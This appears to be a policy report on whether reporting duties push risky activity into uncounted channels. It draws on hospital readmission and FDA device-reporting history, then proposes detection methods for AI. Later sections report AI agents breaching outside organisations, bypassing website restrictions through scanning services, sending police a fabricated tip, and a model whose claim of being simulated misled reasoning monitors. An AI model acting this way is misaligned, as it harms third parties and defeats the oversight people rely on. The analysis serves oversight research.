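People who misuse hosted models are the closest parallel to tax evaders. A fraudster wants to avoid notice, as the owner of an undeclared account does, and can easily switch to a downloaded model. Developers usually have reasons other than avoiding notice for using a model internally. Even among tax evaders, the treaties moved only about a fifth of the deposits, probably because the exchange of information on request carried little risk of detection. Light duties on AI companies may likewise displace little activity, but they may also have little other effect.

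Relabelling is a closer parallel to what developers can do. Calling a company active is about as easy as deciding that a model's internal use isn't "extensive", or that a worrying test was research and not a risk assessment. In the banking system, someone other than the customer is supposed to check the label, but under the American state laws the developer often both chooses the label and files the report, much like the Isle of Man clients whose own entities reported on them.

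The losses in European industry probably arose partly because company accounts were published. California keeps its summaries of internal risk confidential, so rivals learn nothing from them. But if a public report revealed how a developer had built a valuable system, companies not required to report could use that information without disclosing anything in return. A report that described a failure and its consequences, but left out commercially useful details, would give them much less of an advantage.

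## Health care: hospital readmissions and device malfunction reports

When a patient returns to an American hospital soon after going home, the hospital can admit the patient or keep them for observation. Medicare, the federal insurer for older people, counts only an admission as a readmission, for which it may fine the hospital. For about twenty years, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also let some medical device makers report malfunctions outside its public database. In both cases, the figures could make patients' care look better than it was. Researchers have since counted many of the missing events, but they still disagree about whether the fines led hospitals to move patients into uncounted categories.

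### The readmission penalty and what it leaves out

The Affordable Care Act of March 2010 created the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program. Since October 2012, Medicare has cut its payments to hospitals whose patients return as inpatients within 30 days more often than expected. The programme first covered heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. The largest possible cut was initially 1% of a hospital's basic Medicare payments and later rose to 3%. Each year's cut depends on readmissions over three earlier years, so hospitals had a reason to act well before the first cuts.

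Congress wanted hospitals to plan discharges better so that fewer patients would need to come back. But a returning patient doesn't count as a readmission if doctors treat them in the emergency department and send them home, or keep them for observation, a short stay that Medicare pays for differently. Sabbatini, Joynt-Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays*, point out that observation patients often share wards and medical teams with inpatients, and that many of their stays are clinically indistinguishable from short admissions.

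Doctors usually decide in the emergency department whether to admit a patient or place them under observation. *Assessment of Hospital Readmissions From the Emergency Department*, which covers California, Florida and New York from 2010 to 2014, reports that 89% of patients with an unplanned admission came in through the emergency department. If the patient would get the same bed and treatment either way, choosing observation only relabels the stay, much like classing a car's system as driver assistance, but if the patient gets a shorter or simpler stay, the care has changed.

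### Two counts of returning patients

*Readmissions, Observation, and the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* (Zuckerman, Sheingold and colleagues, 2016) used Medicare claims from 3,387 hospitals between October 2007 and May 2015 to test whether observation stays explained the fall in readmissions. For the three targeted conditions, the readmission rate fell from 21.5% to 17.8%, while the share of patients who returned for observation rose from 2.6% to 4.7%.

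The two changes happened at different times. Before the Act, readmissions for these conditions were falling by 0.017 percentage points a month. Between its passage and the first fines they fell by 0.103 points a month, and then they almost levelled off. Observation stays were already rising by 0.020 points a month before the Act, and by 0.025 afterwards. Zuckerman and colleagues also compared hospitals and found that those that cut readmissions most were no more likely than the rest to increase observation stays (correlation −0.03). They concluded that observation stays could not account for the fall in readmissions "in any important way".

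Woolhandler, Himmelstein and colleagues objected in a 2016 letter, *The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, that readmissions had fallen by 3.7 percentage points while observation stays had risen by 2.1, or 57% of the fall. The Affordable Care Act can't have caused all of that rise, because observation stays were already increasing before it passed. If the earlier trends would have continued without the Act, it added 0.005 points a month to observation stays and took 0.086 points a month off readmissions. On that assumption, the added observation stays offset about 6% of the reduction in readmissions (0.005/0.086).

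*Hospital revisits within 30 days after discharge for medical conditions* (Wadhera, Joynt Maddox and colleagues, 2019) included emergency department visits that ended with the patient going home, which Zuckerman and colleagues had left out. It examined about three million hospital stays for the same three conditions between January 2012 and September 2015, and counted every return within 30 days. For every 100 patients discharged, readmissions fell by 0.023 a month, while observation stays rose by 0.022 and emergency visits by 0.023. Over the 45 months, that is about one fewer readmission and two more returns of other kinds per 100 patients. Total returns therefore rose, and Wadhera and colleagues suggested that the programme's apparent success could be "illusory".

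### Why the readings differ

The two papers' data conflict less than their conclusions do. Zuckerman and colleagues found that the combined total of readmissions and observation stays fell between 2010 and 2012 and then rose slightly. They estimated that readmissions for the targeted conditions fell by about 3.1 points in the 30 months before the fines began and by less than 0.2 points in the next 32 months. Wadhera and colleagues' data begin in 2012, so they cover the rise in the combined total but miss most of the fall. Their study therefore can't show how hospitals achieved a reduction in readmissions that had mostly happened by then, and Wadhera and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't examine the earlier years.

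They also had no comparison group of conditions outside the programme, and they measured the total change in each category without subtracting any earlier trend. They found that observation stays rose by 0.022 a month, almost the same as the 0.020 that Zuckerman and colleagues measured before the Act, so most of that rise might have happened anyway. The emergency visits are stronger evidence for their case, because the 2016 results give no grounds for dismissing them.

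Zuckerman and colleagues' comparison between hospitals is weaker than it looks. It appears to use each hospital's rates in single months at the beginning and end of the period, and the average hospital discharged only about 25 patients with the targeted conditions each month. One extra readmission would raise that hospital's rate by four percentage points, more than the national decline. With so much random variation, the correlation could be close to zero even if some hospitals were moving patients into observation. The national trends are better evidence for their conclusion.

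Khera, Wang and colleagues (2020) covered both periods and all three kinds of return in *Post-discharge acute care and outcomes following readmission reduction initiatives*. They used Medicare claims from 2008 to 2016 and placed each patient in only one category, so a patient who visited the emergency department and was later readmitted counted as a readmission.

| Source and period | Fall in readmissions | Rise in uncounted returns | Rise divided by fall |
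|---|---|---|---|
| Zuckerman and colleagues, 2007–2015, totals | 3.7 points | 2.1 points (observation only) | 0.57 |
| Zuckerman and colleagues, 2010–2012, change from earlier trend | 0.086 points a month | 0.005 points a month (observation only) | 0.06 |
| Wadhera and colleagues, 2012–2015 | 0.023 per 100 patients a month | 0.045 per 100 patients a month | 2.0 |
| Khera and colleagues, 2008–2016, heart failure | 0.51 points a year | 0.17 points a year | 0.33 |
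| Khera and colleagues, heart attack | 0.44 points a year | 0.37 points a year | 0.84 |
| Khera and colleagues, pneumonia | 0.33 points a year | 0.17 points a year | 0.52 |

Only the estimate in the second row is meant to isolate the effect of the Act, so the other ratios are not displacement rates. Khera and colleagues found that total returns fell significantly for heart failure and pneumonia and held steady only for heart attacks, yet they conclude that total returns stayed the same.

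They also looked at patients who came back between 31 and 90 days after discharge, when a readmission no longer counts against the hospital. If hospitals were using observation only to avoid fines, it should have grown much faster in the first 30 days. For heart failure and pneumonia, it grew at about the same rate in both periods. For heart attacks, it grew faster in the first 30 days, as did emergency visits for heart attacks and heart failure. When Khera and colleagues allowed for earlier trends, growth in emergency visits sped up after the fines began, by about a quarter of the fall in readmissions at that time. So there was probably some displacement, but much less than the totals suggest.

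### Counting the first stay as well

Medicare counts a readmission only if the patient's first stay was an inpatient admission, so a return after an observation stay doesn't count, even if the patient is then admitted. Sabbatini and colleagues therefore recalculated the readmission rate with observation stays included both as first stays and as returns, using almost nine million hospital stays, mostly from 2009 to 2015. The rate for targeted conditions fell by 1.48 percentage points on the official definition but by 0.66 points with observation stays included, so more than half of the apparent improvement disappeared.

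Sabbatini and colleagues then compared the targeted conditions with others that the programme did not penalise. Readmissions for the targeted conditions fell 0.35 points more than for the others under the official definition. They fell 0.10 points less on the full count, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers concluded that the programme may have achieved little.

Their figures do not show that hospitals used observation to avoid fines, though. When they added observation stays only as returns, the fall shrank by 0.76 points for the targeted conditions and by 0.71 points for the others, so observation was replacing readmissions almost as quickly where there was no fine. The targeted conditions still improved by 0.31 points more than the others, compared with 0.35 on the official definition. That implies a displacement rate of roughly 0.1, close to the 0.06 from Zuckerman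 and colleagues' trends. Both estimates are rough and could be too low if the fines led hospitals to change their practices for all patients. A hospital that opens an observation unit to avoid readmissions for heart failure will probably use it for other patients too.

The programme's remaining advantage disappeared only when Sabbatini and colleagues also counted observation stays as first stays. This change mattered most for non-targeted conditions, which carried no fines. Suppose a hospital discharges 100 inpatients and 20 return, a rate of 20%. If it instead keeps the ten mildest cases for observation, and one of those ten returns, Medicare counts 19 returns among 90 patients, or 21.1%, although the same people come back. Observation patients with non-targeted conditions did return less often than inpatients, and their share of stays grew from 14% to 21%. Leaving them out made progress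 on those conditions look smaller than it was, which made the programme look better by comparison.

Other policies also encouraged observation. Medicare's auditors were refusing to pay for short inpatient stays they considered unnecessary, and a later rule advised hospitals not to admit patients they expected to keep for less than two midnights. A hospital worried about these policies would use observation more even without readmission fines. *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program and Observation Hospitalizations* cites Figueroa and colleagues, who found that a fall in avoidable first admissions was also largely a shift to observation. Readmission fines can't directly explain that shift, because those patients weren't returning.

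It's also unclear how much of the fall in readmissions the programme caused. In 2011 Medicare began accepting up to 25 diagnoses on a claim instead of nine, which made patients look sicker and improved hospitals' risk-adjusted results. Sabbatini and colleagues cite estimates that this change accounts for half to two thirds of the fall after the programme's announcement. In their own data, readmissions fell more at hospitals exempt from the programme than at those it covered. The exempt group includes many small rural hospitals, so the comparison isn't conclusive. If the programme caused little of the fall, it can't have moved many patients from readmission into care that the measure doesn't count.

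*Emergency Department and Observation Revisits and the Hospital Readmission Reduction Program* (Pyakuryal, Pudasainee and colleagues, 2025) reports that Medicare's measure still counted only inpatient readmissions as of July 2025.

### Whether the uncounted care was worse

Any harm from displacement also depends on k, the relative harm of the uncounted care. A patient with a mild problem may be better off going home after a few hours. Wadhera and colleagues cite research in which patients were more satisfied with observation than with an inpatient stay, although observation could cost them more. They also cite research that found more early deaths at hospitals that tended to send emergency patients home.

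Earlier work by Wadhera and others had linked the programme to more deaths after discharge among patients with heart failure and pneumonia. Khera and colleagues found that the death rate after discharge rose only for heart failure, from 8.4% to 8.8% between 2008 and 2016, and that the rise began before the programme. The rise occurred among patients who had not returned to a hospital at all, so poor care in observation units or emergency departments can't explain it directly. Of the heart failure patients who died without returning, 45% had been discharged to a hospice. Heart failure patients who returned only for observation had a death rate of 4.5%, compared with 13.2% for those readmitted. This gap suggests that hospitals weren't routinely using observation for people in grave danger, but it doesn't show that observation is safer, because doctors probably chose healthier patients for it.

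### Device reports outside the public database

Medical device makers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the FDA. The FDA normally publishes these reports in a database called MAUDE, which doctors and engineers search when they suspect a device is faulty. Under a programme called alternative summary reporting, makers could get an exemption for particular well-known problems and instead send the FDA periodic spreadsheets, which did not appear in MAUDE.

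The programme began partly because reporting had improved. Kaiser Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* gives the account of Larry Kessler, a former FDA official who proposed it. After scandals over under-reporting, device companies faced criminal penalties, and about 15 reviewers began to receive thousands of reports each month, many of them nearly identical. Kessler thought spreadsheets would help reviewers spot new problems and sudden increases.

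Jeff Shuren, then head of the FDA's device centre, says in *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting* that the programme began in 1997 and that the agency eventually granted 108 exemptions. Kessler says it launched in 2000, with a short, public list of exempt devices. By 2019 the FDA would not give journalists a full list. Makers sent 431,000 reports through the programme in 2014 and 481,000 in 2017. They still had to report deaths in MAUDE, but the exemptions covered some serious injuries as well as malfunctions.

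Few outsiders knew of the programme. Robert Califf, who led the FDA until 2017, told Kaiser Health News that he had never heard of it. The leading device experts at ECRI, a nonprofit that advises hospitals on device safety, had not heard of it either.

### How the reports became public

In late 2018 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists revealed that breast implant makers had used summary reports for thousands of apparent injuries. According to ICIJ's *FDA releases vast trove of hidden medical device injury and malfunction reports*, the number grew to more than 350,000 after the FDA disclosed more. On 7 March 2019 Kaiser Health News reported that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone into a hidden database since 2016.

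The FDA announced in May that it would end the programme (Brennan, 2019, *FDA to End Alternative Summary Reporting for Devices*). In June it revoked the exemptions that the last 13 manufacturers held for dental implants, implantable defibrillators and pacemaker electrodes, and it published the old records. ICIJ counts more than six million of these records and Kaiser Health News 5.7 million.

The agency had already been winding the programme down. In 2017 it revoked most of the exemptions and required the remaining makers to file a public companion report with the number of events each quarter. Anyone who wanted the details had to make a freedom of information request, which could take up to two years. The journalists probably hastened the programme's end and the release of the older records, but the reform had begun without them.

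A newer programme lets makers of more than 5,600 types of device report malfunctions, but not deaths or serious injuries, in quarterly summaries that appear in MAUDE. The FDA also had an exemption that let makers combine injuries alleged in lawsuits, so a single public "injury" report on pelvic mesh could cover as many as 1,175 patients. Another let makers combine deaths recorded in medical registries, and one company reported as many as 347 deaths in a single filing. Someone who counts the reports in MAUDE without reading them would count each of these as one.

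### Safer devices on paper

Surgical staplers cut and seal tissue, and a patient can bleed to death if one fails on a major vessel. In 2016 MAUDE received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while the hidden database received nearly 10,000, so the public could see fewer than 1% of the reports. Douglas Kwazneski, a surgeon who had seen a stapler lock during an operation, searched MAUDE and found nothing similar. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two thirds had experienced a malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

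The exemptions also distorted comparisons between companies. Medtronic, the market leader, told Kaiser Health News that it had used them for stapler reports until July 2017. Its main competitor, Ethicon, said it had not. A surgeon comparing the two in MAUDE would have seen all of Ethicon's reports but only some of Medtronic's. Christine Posin, a consultant to device companies, said that sales representatives could print out the public reports on a rival's product and offer their own product instead.

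A product could suddenly look much more dangerous when its reporting exemption ended. Medtronic reported 1,000 malfunctions or injuries involving surgical staples (not staplers) in 2015 and 11,000 in 2018. Some of that increase may have been real, but the end of the exemption probably explains most of it.

More than 99% of the events were missing from the public record, but that isn't evidence of displacement. A stapler that jammed in 2016 would have jammed whichever database the maker used, and the FDA received the report either way. Readmissions are harder to interpret because hospitals could change both how they treated patients and how they classified return visits. The fall in readmissions alone couldn't show whether patients were staying well or returning under another classification. Counting observation stays and emergency visits showed that many were still returning, but researchers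 also needed earlier trends and data on conditions not subject to fines to judge how much of the shift the programme had caused.

Secrecy may still have affected how people behaved. Kaiser Health News later interviewed Bonner, a retired doctor who decided to sue Covidien, Medtronic's stapler business, after learning of the hidden reports. She argued that public knowledge of the failures might have led the company to design a safer stapler. No one has tested that claim, but the FDA's response gives it some support. The agency had been receiving the stapler reports for nearly twenty years. According to Kaiser Health News' *FDA Announces Sweeping Plan To Review Safety Of Surgical Staplers*, it announced a review of the devices, including seven years of the hidden reports, one day after the March 2019 article. In 2021 it placed the staplers under stricter oversight. Confidential filing under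 the AI laws carries the same risk that an agency will have the information and nobody outside will be able to ask why it hasn't acted.

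## How to detect a coverage gap and test for displacement

Medicare kept a claim for every visit, whether or not the visit could lead to a fine, so researchers could count the patients whom the readmission figures left out. Nobody holds a comparable record of AI use. An investigator therefore has to list the activities that a reporting or evaluation duty doesn't cover, find other records of them, and compare those records from before and after the duty began.

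### The coverage grid

A coverage grid has a row for each channel and a column for each duty. In each cell, the investigator writes what triggers the duty in that channel, or marks the cell empty if nothing does. The grid below covers a model under California's law. Its last column lists possible second measures, which are independent records of the same activity that also include the uncovered channels.

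| Channel | Public report on the model | Incident report | Possible second measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's app or programming interface | Release | Critical safety incident | Stored conversations, billing records, victims' reports |
| Internal use | Empty, apart from confidential risk summaries | Critical safety incident | Transcripts of test runs, computing use, outside scans |
| Cloud reseller | Release | Critical safety incident, if the developer hears of it | Reseller's logs and bills |
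| Downloaded weights | Release of the original; empty for altered copies | Critical safety incident, if the developer hears of it | Victims' reports, outside scans, hosting companies' bills |

A simple tick for "covered" would be misleading, because the incident reporting duty applies to internal use but the state decided that the Hugging Face breach fell outside the definition. An investigator should test each filled cell against a few realistic events and mark it as weak if most would go unreported.

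The rows should come from how a company actually runs its models, because its published policies may leave a channel out. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives an example. In May 2025, Anthropic began deploying models with filters against requests for help with biological weapons. Until April 2026, those filters did not work on the platforms where outside contractors chatted with its models and rated the answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the recording of suspicious requests, so only the raw transcripts could have revealed the gap, not the filters' own records. A second measure is therefore of little use if the same fault can disable both it and the safeguard.

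### Searching old transcripts

Anthropic began searching its past cybersecurity tests on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. It was looking for runs in which Claude had reached the internet from a test that should have been sealed off. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and by the next day had found three breaches of outside organisations, across six runs. Anthropic managed to contact two of the victims, and neither had noticed anything, so a register that relied on victims' complaints would have missed both breaches.

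The July search also missed a breach. Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent overlooked a set of runs that had internet access. The company found these runs in August while gathering material for METR, and they contained a fourth breach, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. An automatic filter looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, to Claude to review more closely. Anthropic reported in September that the search had found the same four breaches and nothing else as severe.

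On 9 October Anthropic disclosed more unintended actions by Claude, some of them on American government websites. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, lists exploiting software flaws to run commands, submitting forms without permission and getting round restrictions on data. According to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*, Anthropic had by then extended its review to cover internal use, training and search tests on live websites.

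On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. The tip was classed as spam and never reached a detective. Anthropic told the police in October, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" (The Business Times, *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*).

| Anthropic's search | Transcripts covered | Result |
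|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | 141,006 cybersecurity test runs | Three breaches, in six runs |
| August | A set the July search had missed | A fourth breach, from January |
| Reported in September | About 481 million, including training runs | The same four, and nothing as severe |
| Reported in October | Also tests on live websites and internal use | Four kinds of less severe action |

The number of known incidents grew because Anthropic looked in more places and counted milder events, not because Claude was behaving worse. Anyone who compares two periods has to search both in the same way. Otherwise, a company that improves its search in the month a law takes effect will appear to have a sudden rise in incidents.

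An AI model used to check another can also be misled by what that model writes. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed the most serious breach. The model, Mythos 5, had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitors treated this as true. Network logs would help because they record which addresses a model contacted, regardless of what it wrote.

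In a letter to Anthropic, US Rep. Casar's office argued that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the breaches. That is a fair criticism of its monitoring at the time. But the company found three breaches within a day of starting to look through its stored transcripts, which would have been impossible if it had deleted them.

An outside investigator also needs to know whether the transcripts are complete. METR (2026) says that OpenAI supplied a more comprehensive set in mid-August, after the investigators of the Hugging Face attack pointed out gaps in what they had received. Investigators can check for such gaps by comparing transcripts with computing records. If a developer's machines did 100 units of work in a month, and its transcripts and training records account for only 80, the investigator should ask about the other 20. The computing records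 can't show what the missing work was, but they are hard to falsify when a cloud company issues the bill.

Companies also have a legal reason to keep poor records. McGregor (2026) explains in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that a plaintiff's lawyer would want to find a frank written account of what went wrong. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and hoped companies would contribute to it. He says many instead collect complaints, bug reports and notes on model flaws without calling them incidents. An investigator should ask for these records too, since a request for "incident reports" may produce nothing.

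### Traces on other people's websites

Outsiders can find some evidence of internal activity without the developer's cooperation. Transluce, an independent research lab, found such evidence on urlquery.net, a free service that opens a web address for the user and publishes a report on what it finds. An agent with restricted internet access can use such a service to fetch pages it can't reach directly, and each request may leave a public record.

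In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) published about 30,000 scans that agents may have made. In the earliest clear case, on 6 March 2026, an agent was looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics. It first requested the data directly, then tried a service that turns web pages into text, and finally packed a small program into a web address. Thousands of requests using the same technique followed from mid-April. These requests were for many of the same sources sought by the OpenAI agents that had used the German wiki as a message board, and their number collapsed on the same day as the wiki activity.

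The March case came at least two months before the wiki activity, the Hugging Face breach and an attack on RubyGems, a library of shared software. Anthropic's fourth breach happened even earlier, in January. Cable and colleagues also found cruder requests from November 2025, but they are less confident that the same agents made them.

In May and June, the agents tried to hack three providers of public data after ordinary requests failed. None of the attempts appears to have succeeded. Cable and colleagues tie two of them to OpenAI's agents using circumstantial evidence from their targets, methods and timing.

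The scans can't give a full count of the agents' activity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI agent hacking spree widens to Australia, targeting government website* (2026) notes that on 14 June agents created a disposable email address and tried to register an account with urlquery.net, where account holders can make private scans. If the agents had switched to private scans, their public activity would have fallen while their total activity stayed the same, and an observer could have mistaken the drop for an improvement.

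Another public record partly makes up for this. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) adds data from Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that saves pages on request. It reports failed hacking attempts against the US Department of Education and Canada's national archives, and aggressive but milder probing of many other government sites. It found no case in these records of an agent obtaining non-public information.

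Outside scans can also reach other developers' models. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists an October entry in which agents running MiniMax, GLM and Grok models tried to get past website restrictions during public benchmark tests. In another entry from the same day, neither the model nor the operator is known. This is a serious problem for measuring displacement, because a request that could have come from either a developer's laboratory or someone's downloaded model can't be assigned to a channel.

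Victims sometimes know more. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 in which agents probed the research organisation's site and impersonated its staff. Epoch AI traced them to an alignment evaluation involving another company, Trajectory Labs. But neither of the Anthropic victims mentioned above had noticed an intruder, so victims' reports probably over-represent organisations that watch their systems closely.

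### Matching incidents to company filings

An investigator can also start from known incidents and check how many of them a reader of an official record would have expected. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) did this in *Whose Risks Count?*, using filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Companies registered with the SEC must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, including risks from AI. They therefore have to disclose a risk of harm to anyone else only if it may cost the company money.

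The dataset contains 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. AI models sorted the incidents and the relevant passages in the filings into 24 types of risk, and human checks agreed closely with the results. For 1,901 of the incidents, the company involved had made filings both before and after the incident.

Half of those 1,901 incidents (950) involved a type of risk that the company had not disclosed before the incident or in its next filing. Companies reported only 33 of the incidents (1.7%). Filings covered the risk type for 67% of system failures, such as false answers and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. For example, Alphabet had already disclosed the type of risk involved when Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the type involved when changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic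 to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. A harm spread across the public rarely gives one person grounds to sue, so it may never become a financial risk to the company.

The share of incidents with an undisclosed risk type fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Companies may have been describing their risks better, or adding general AI warnings that match almost anything. Allmendinger and colleagues cite earlier research which found that, after the SEC's 2011 cybersecurity guidance, companies began to disclose cyber risks whether or not they were exposed to them. Only 1% of the AI incidents led a company to revise its text to mention the incident or the product involved, which suggests that many of the warnings are general.

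Private companies are a larger gap. OpenAI doesn't file with the SEC, yet the databases link it to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. Of the 9,001 incidents, 6,771 involved no registered company. None of this establishes displacement, since nobody has shown that OpenAI stayed private to avoid disclosing AI risks.

### Estimating what every list has missed

Researchers can use two incomplete lists of incidents to estimate how many incidents are missing from both. Ecologists developed this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, then count how many animals in the next catch are marked.

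Suppose one list has 60 incidents, another has 50, and 20 appear on both. The first list contains 20 of the second list's 50 incidents, or 40%. If it also contains 40% of all incidents, the total is 60/0.4 = 150. In general,

N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 60 × 50 / 20 = 150,

where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of incidents they share. The two lists together contain 60 + 50 − 20 = 90 different incidents, so an estimated 60 are on neither. With lists this short, chance matters a good deal. A common version of the formula that corrects for small samples gives 147, with a 95% range of roughly 110 to 185.

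The method assumes that being on one list makes an incident no more likely to be on the other. Two lists that both depend on the press break this assumption. Suppose there were 300 incidents, but newspapers covered only 150. Both lists draw from those 150, so the formula correctly estimates the number covered but misses the other 150. If both lists also favour the most sensational stories, they might share 30 incidents instead of 20, and the estimate falls to 60 × 50 / 30 = 100. The databases that Allmendinger and colleagues used rely on media coverage, so matching one against another would produce too low a total.

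Epidemiologists have had the same problem when counting workplace injuries by matching employers' injury reports with workers' compensation claims. A worker who fears dismissal may hide an injury from both systems, and an employer who leaves an injury out of its records may also discourage the claim. Such injuries are missing from both lists more often than they would be if the lists were independent, so the estimate is again too low.

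A developer's transcript search and a set of outside scans would make a better pair, because an incident needn't reach the newspapers to appear in either. But both need to cover the same channel. If the transcripts come from a hosted service and most of the scans record downloaded models, the two will hardly overlap, and the formula will give a total that is far too high. The investigator should make a separate estimate for each channel.

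### Usage figures for each channel

Even a complete count of incidents doesn't show whether a channel is becoming more dangerous. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) separate three influences on the count: how readily people report incidents, how much they use the systems, and how often that use causes harm. They tested their approach on conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and the results show that a single disclosure can hide any real trend. The minimum number of cases in the AI Incident Database rose from two for 2024 to more than 10,000 for 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from a few entries that each summarised many conversations, including one entry that drew on a statement by OpenAI about its users.

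The same change in incident counts can result from a shift in activity or a change in risk. Suppose monthly incidents fall from 100 to 80 on a hosted service and rise from 20 to 40 on downloaded models. If use of the hosted service fell from 50 million tasks to 40 million, and use of downloaded models rose from 10 million to 20 million, then activity moved, but neither channel became more dangerous, because both still have two incidents per million tasks. If usage stayed the same in both, no activity moved, and the hosted service became safer while downloaded models became twice as dangerous.

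*The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) treats automated driving as the one field where usage figures are mostly available, since companies know how far their cars drive. Even there, NHTSA's order doesn't require companies to supply their mileage. For AI agents, it isn't obvious what to count. The runs in which Claude attacked real organisations lasted between 10 and 34 hours each, so counting one of them the same as a single short question would make little sense. Hours of agent activity would be a fairer unit.

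An incident rate should also count only the runs in which the incident could have happened. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which agents took unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. In its July review, Anthropic found breaches in 6 of 141,006 runs, or 0.004%. But the institute deliberately gave its agents internet access, whereas Anthropic counted every run that might have had it. The institute also counted any unauthorised action, not just breaches. A useful comparison would need the number of Anthropic's runs that actually had internet access.

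### Telling displacement from an old gap

Criminologists expect people to find other routes to an offence when one is blocked, and Lemieux and Abouzeid describe this as a standard result of crime prevention. We can't test it with their 18 AI incidents, which became public only because someone disclosed or noticed them. A test needs data from before the duty began and a comparison that shows what would have happened without it.

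The most direct test compares covered and uncovered channels before and after the duty begins. If the uncovered channel was already growing by 5% a month and continues to do so, the gap predates the duty. If growth jumps to 12% when the duty begins, while similar activity that the duty doesn't affect keeps growing at its old rate, displacement becomes a plausible explanation. The covered channel should then also shrink, or grow more slowly than expected, because displacement moves activity out of it.

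Where a rule has a numerical threshold, an investigator can also test for displacement by looking for a cluster of cases just below it. For example, the EU rule for companies that modify someone else's model applies once the modification uses a third of the original training compute. Suppose the investigator expects about ten modifications in each three-point band, based on the figures on either side, but finds 17 between 30% and 33% and only three between 34% and 37%. Around seven companies then seem to have stopped just short of the limit. The investigator should check that the cluster was absent before the EU guidelines set the threshold, and should look at computing bills, because companies may have understated how much compute they used. The same test would show very little at California's threshold of 10^26 operations, because so few developers train models near it.

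The third kind of evidence is timing. Satellite data showed that air pollution dipped on the days when monitors were running. An investigator could look for a similar pattern in AI by checking whether the dates on which a company gave its internal agents new permissions, retrained them or switched off safeguards cluster just after its quarterly summaries to California. Product launches and financial quarters could produce the same pattern, so the investigator would also need the dates of such changes at companies that don't file summaries. Unusual timing alone would show that a company was avoiding observation, but not that it had moved activity to another channel.

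### A study of New York's law

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so researchers can still collect data before then. But the law's effect would be hard to measure. The largest developers already have to report the same kinds of incident in California, so the main change for them is the shorter deadline. A developer is unlikely to run a separate service for New York, which rules out a simple comparison between states. Illinois's law also begins at about the same time, so a study would measure the combined effect of the two new laws on top of California's.

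A developer that must report quickly may cut off customers who use its models for risky work, and some of those customers may switch to downloaded models run by hosting companies with no duty to report. Researchers could test for this by comparing hacking-related tasks, which might lead to a reportable incident, with ordinary programming, which rarely would. If downloaded models have just become cheaper or better, both kinds of work should move to them. The figures below are invented and start from equal volumes to keep the arithmetic simple.

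| Thousands of tasks a month | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking-related, on covered developers' services | 1,000 | 900 | −100 |
| Ordinary programming, on covered developers' services | 1,000 | 980 | −20 |
| Hacking-related, on downloaded models at hosting companies | 200 | 260 | +60 |
| Ordinary programming, on downloaded models at hosting companies | 200 | 230 | +30 |

Once the changes in ordinary programming are subtracted, the laws account for a fall of 80 and a rise of 30, so the displacement rate is 30/80, or about 0.38. Without that subtraction, it would be 60/100, or 0.6. The 0.38 figure is a minimum because it leaves out people who run models on their own machines.

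A developer could also relabel some of its tests as evaluations designed to elicit deception, which the laws exclude. To detect this, researchers would need dated test plans going back to 2025, before California's law introduced the exclusion. If the label became more common in January 2026 but not in January 2027, New York's law would be an unlikely cause.

The study would need monthly figures from at least the beginning of 2026 to the end of 2027:

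- agent hours and computing use in each channel, from the developers, resellers and hosting companies;
- incidents and near misses, found by running one fixed search over every month's transcripts;
- the reports that companies file with New York;
- outside scans and victims' reports, as a check on the companies' own records.

Much of this data is confidential, so an auditor or a state agency would probably have to hold it. New York's reports don't have to state whether a model was hosted or downloaded, so they can't replace the hosting companies' data.

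The effects of several events in 2026 could be mistaken for the law's. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers in August. In October, Ghaffary reports, the Trump administration said that AI companies must notify the parties their models affect. ITmedia reports that Anthropic decided to cut internet access for all internal evaluations until it had confirmed that its safeguards worked. If Anthropic restored access in January 2027, the month the law took effect, incidents might rise for reasons unrelated to the law. Researchers should record the dates of such decisions and repeat the analysis with a false start date, such as 1 April 2026. If they find an equally large "effect" at that date, the method is detecting something other than the law's effect.

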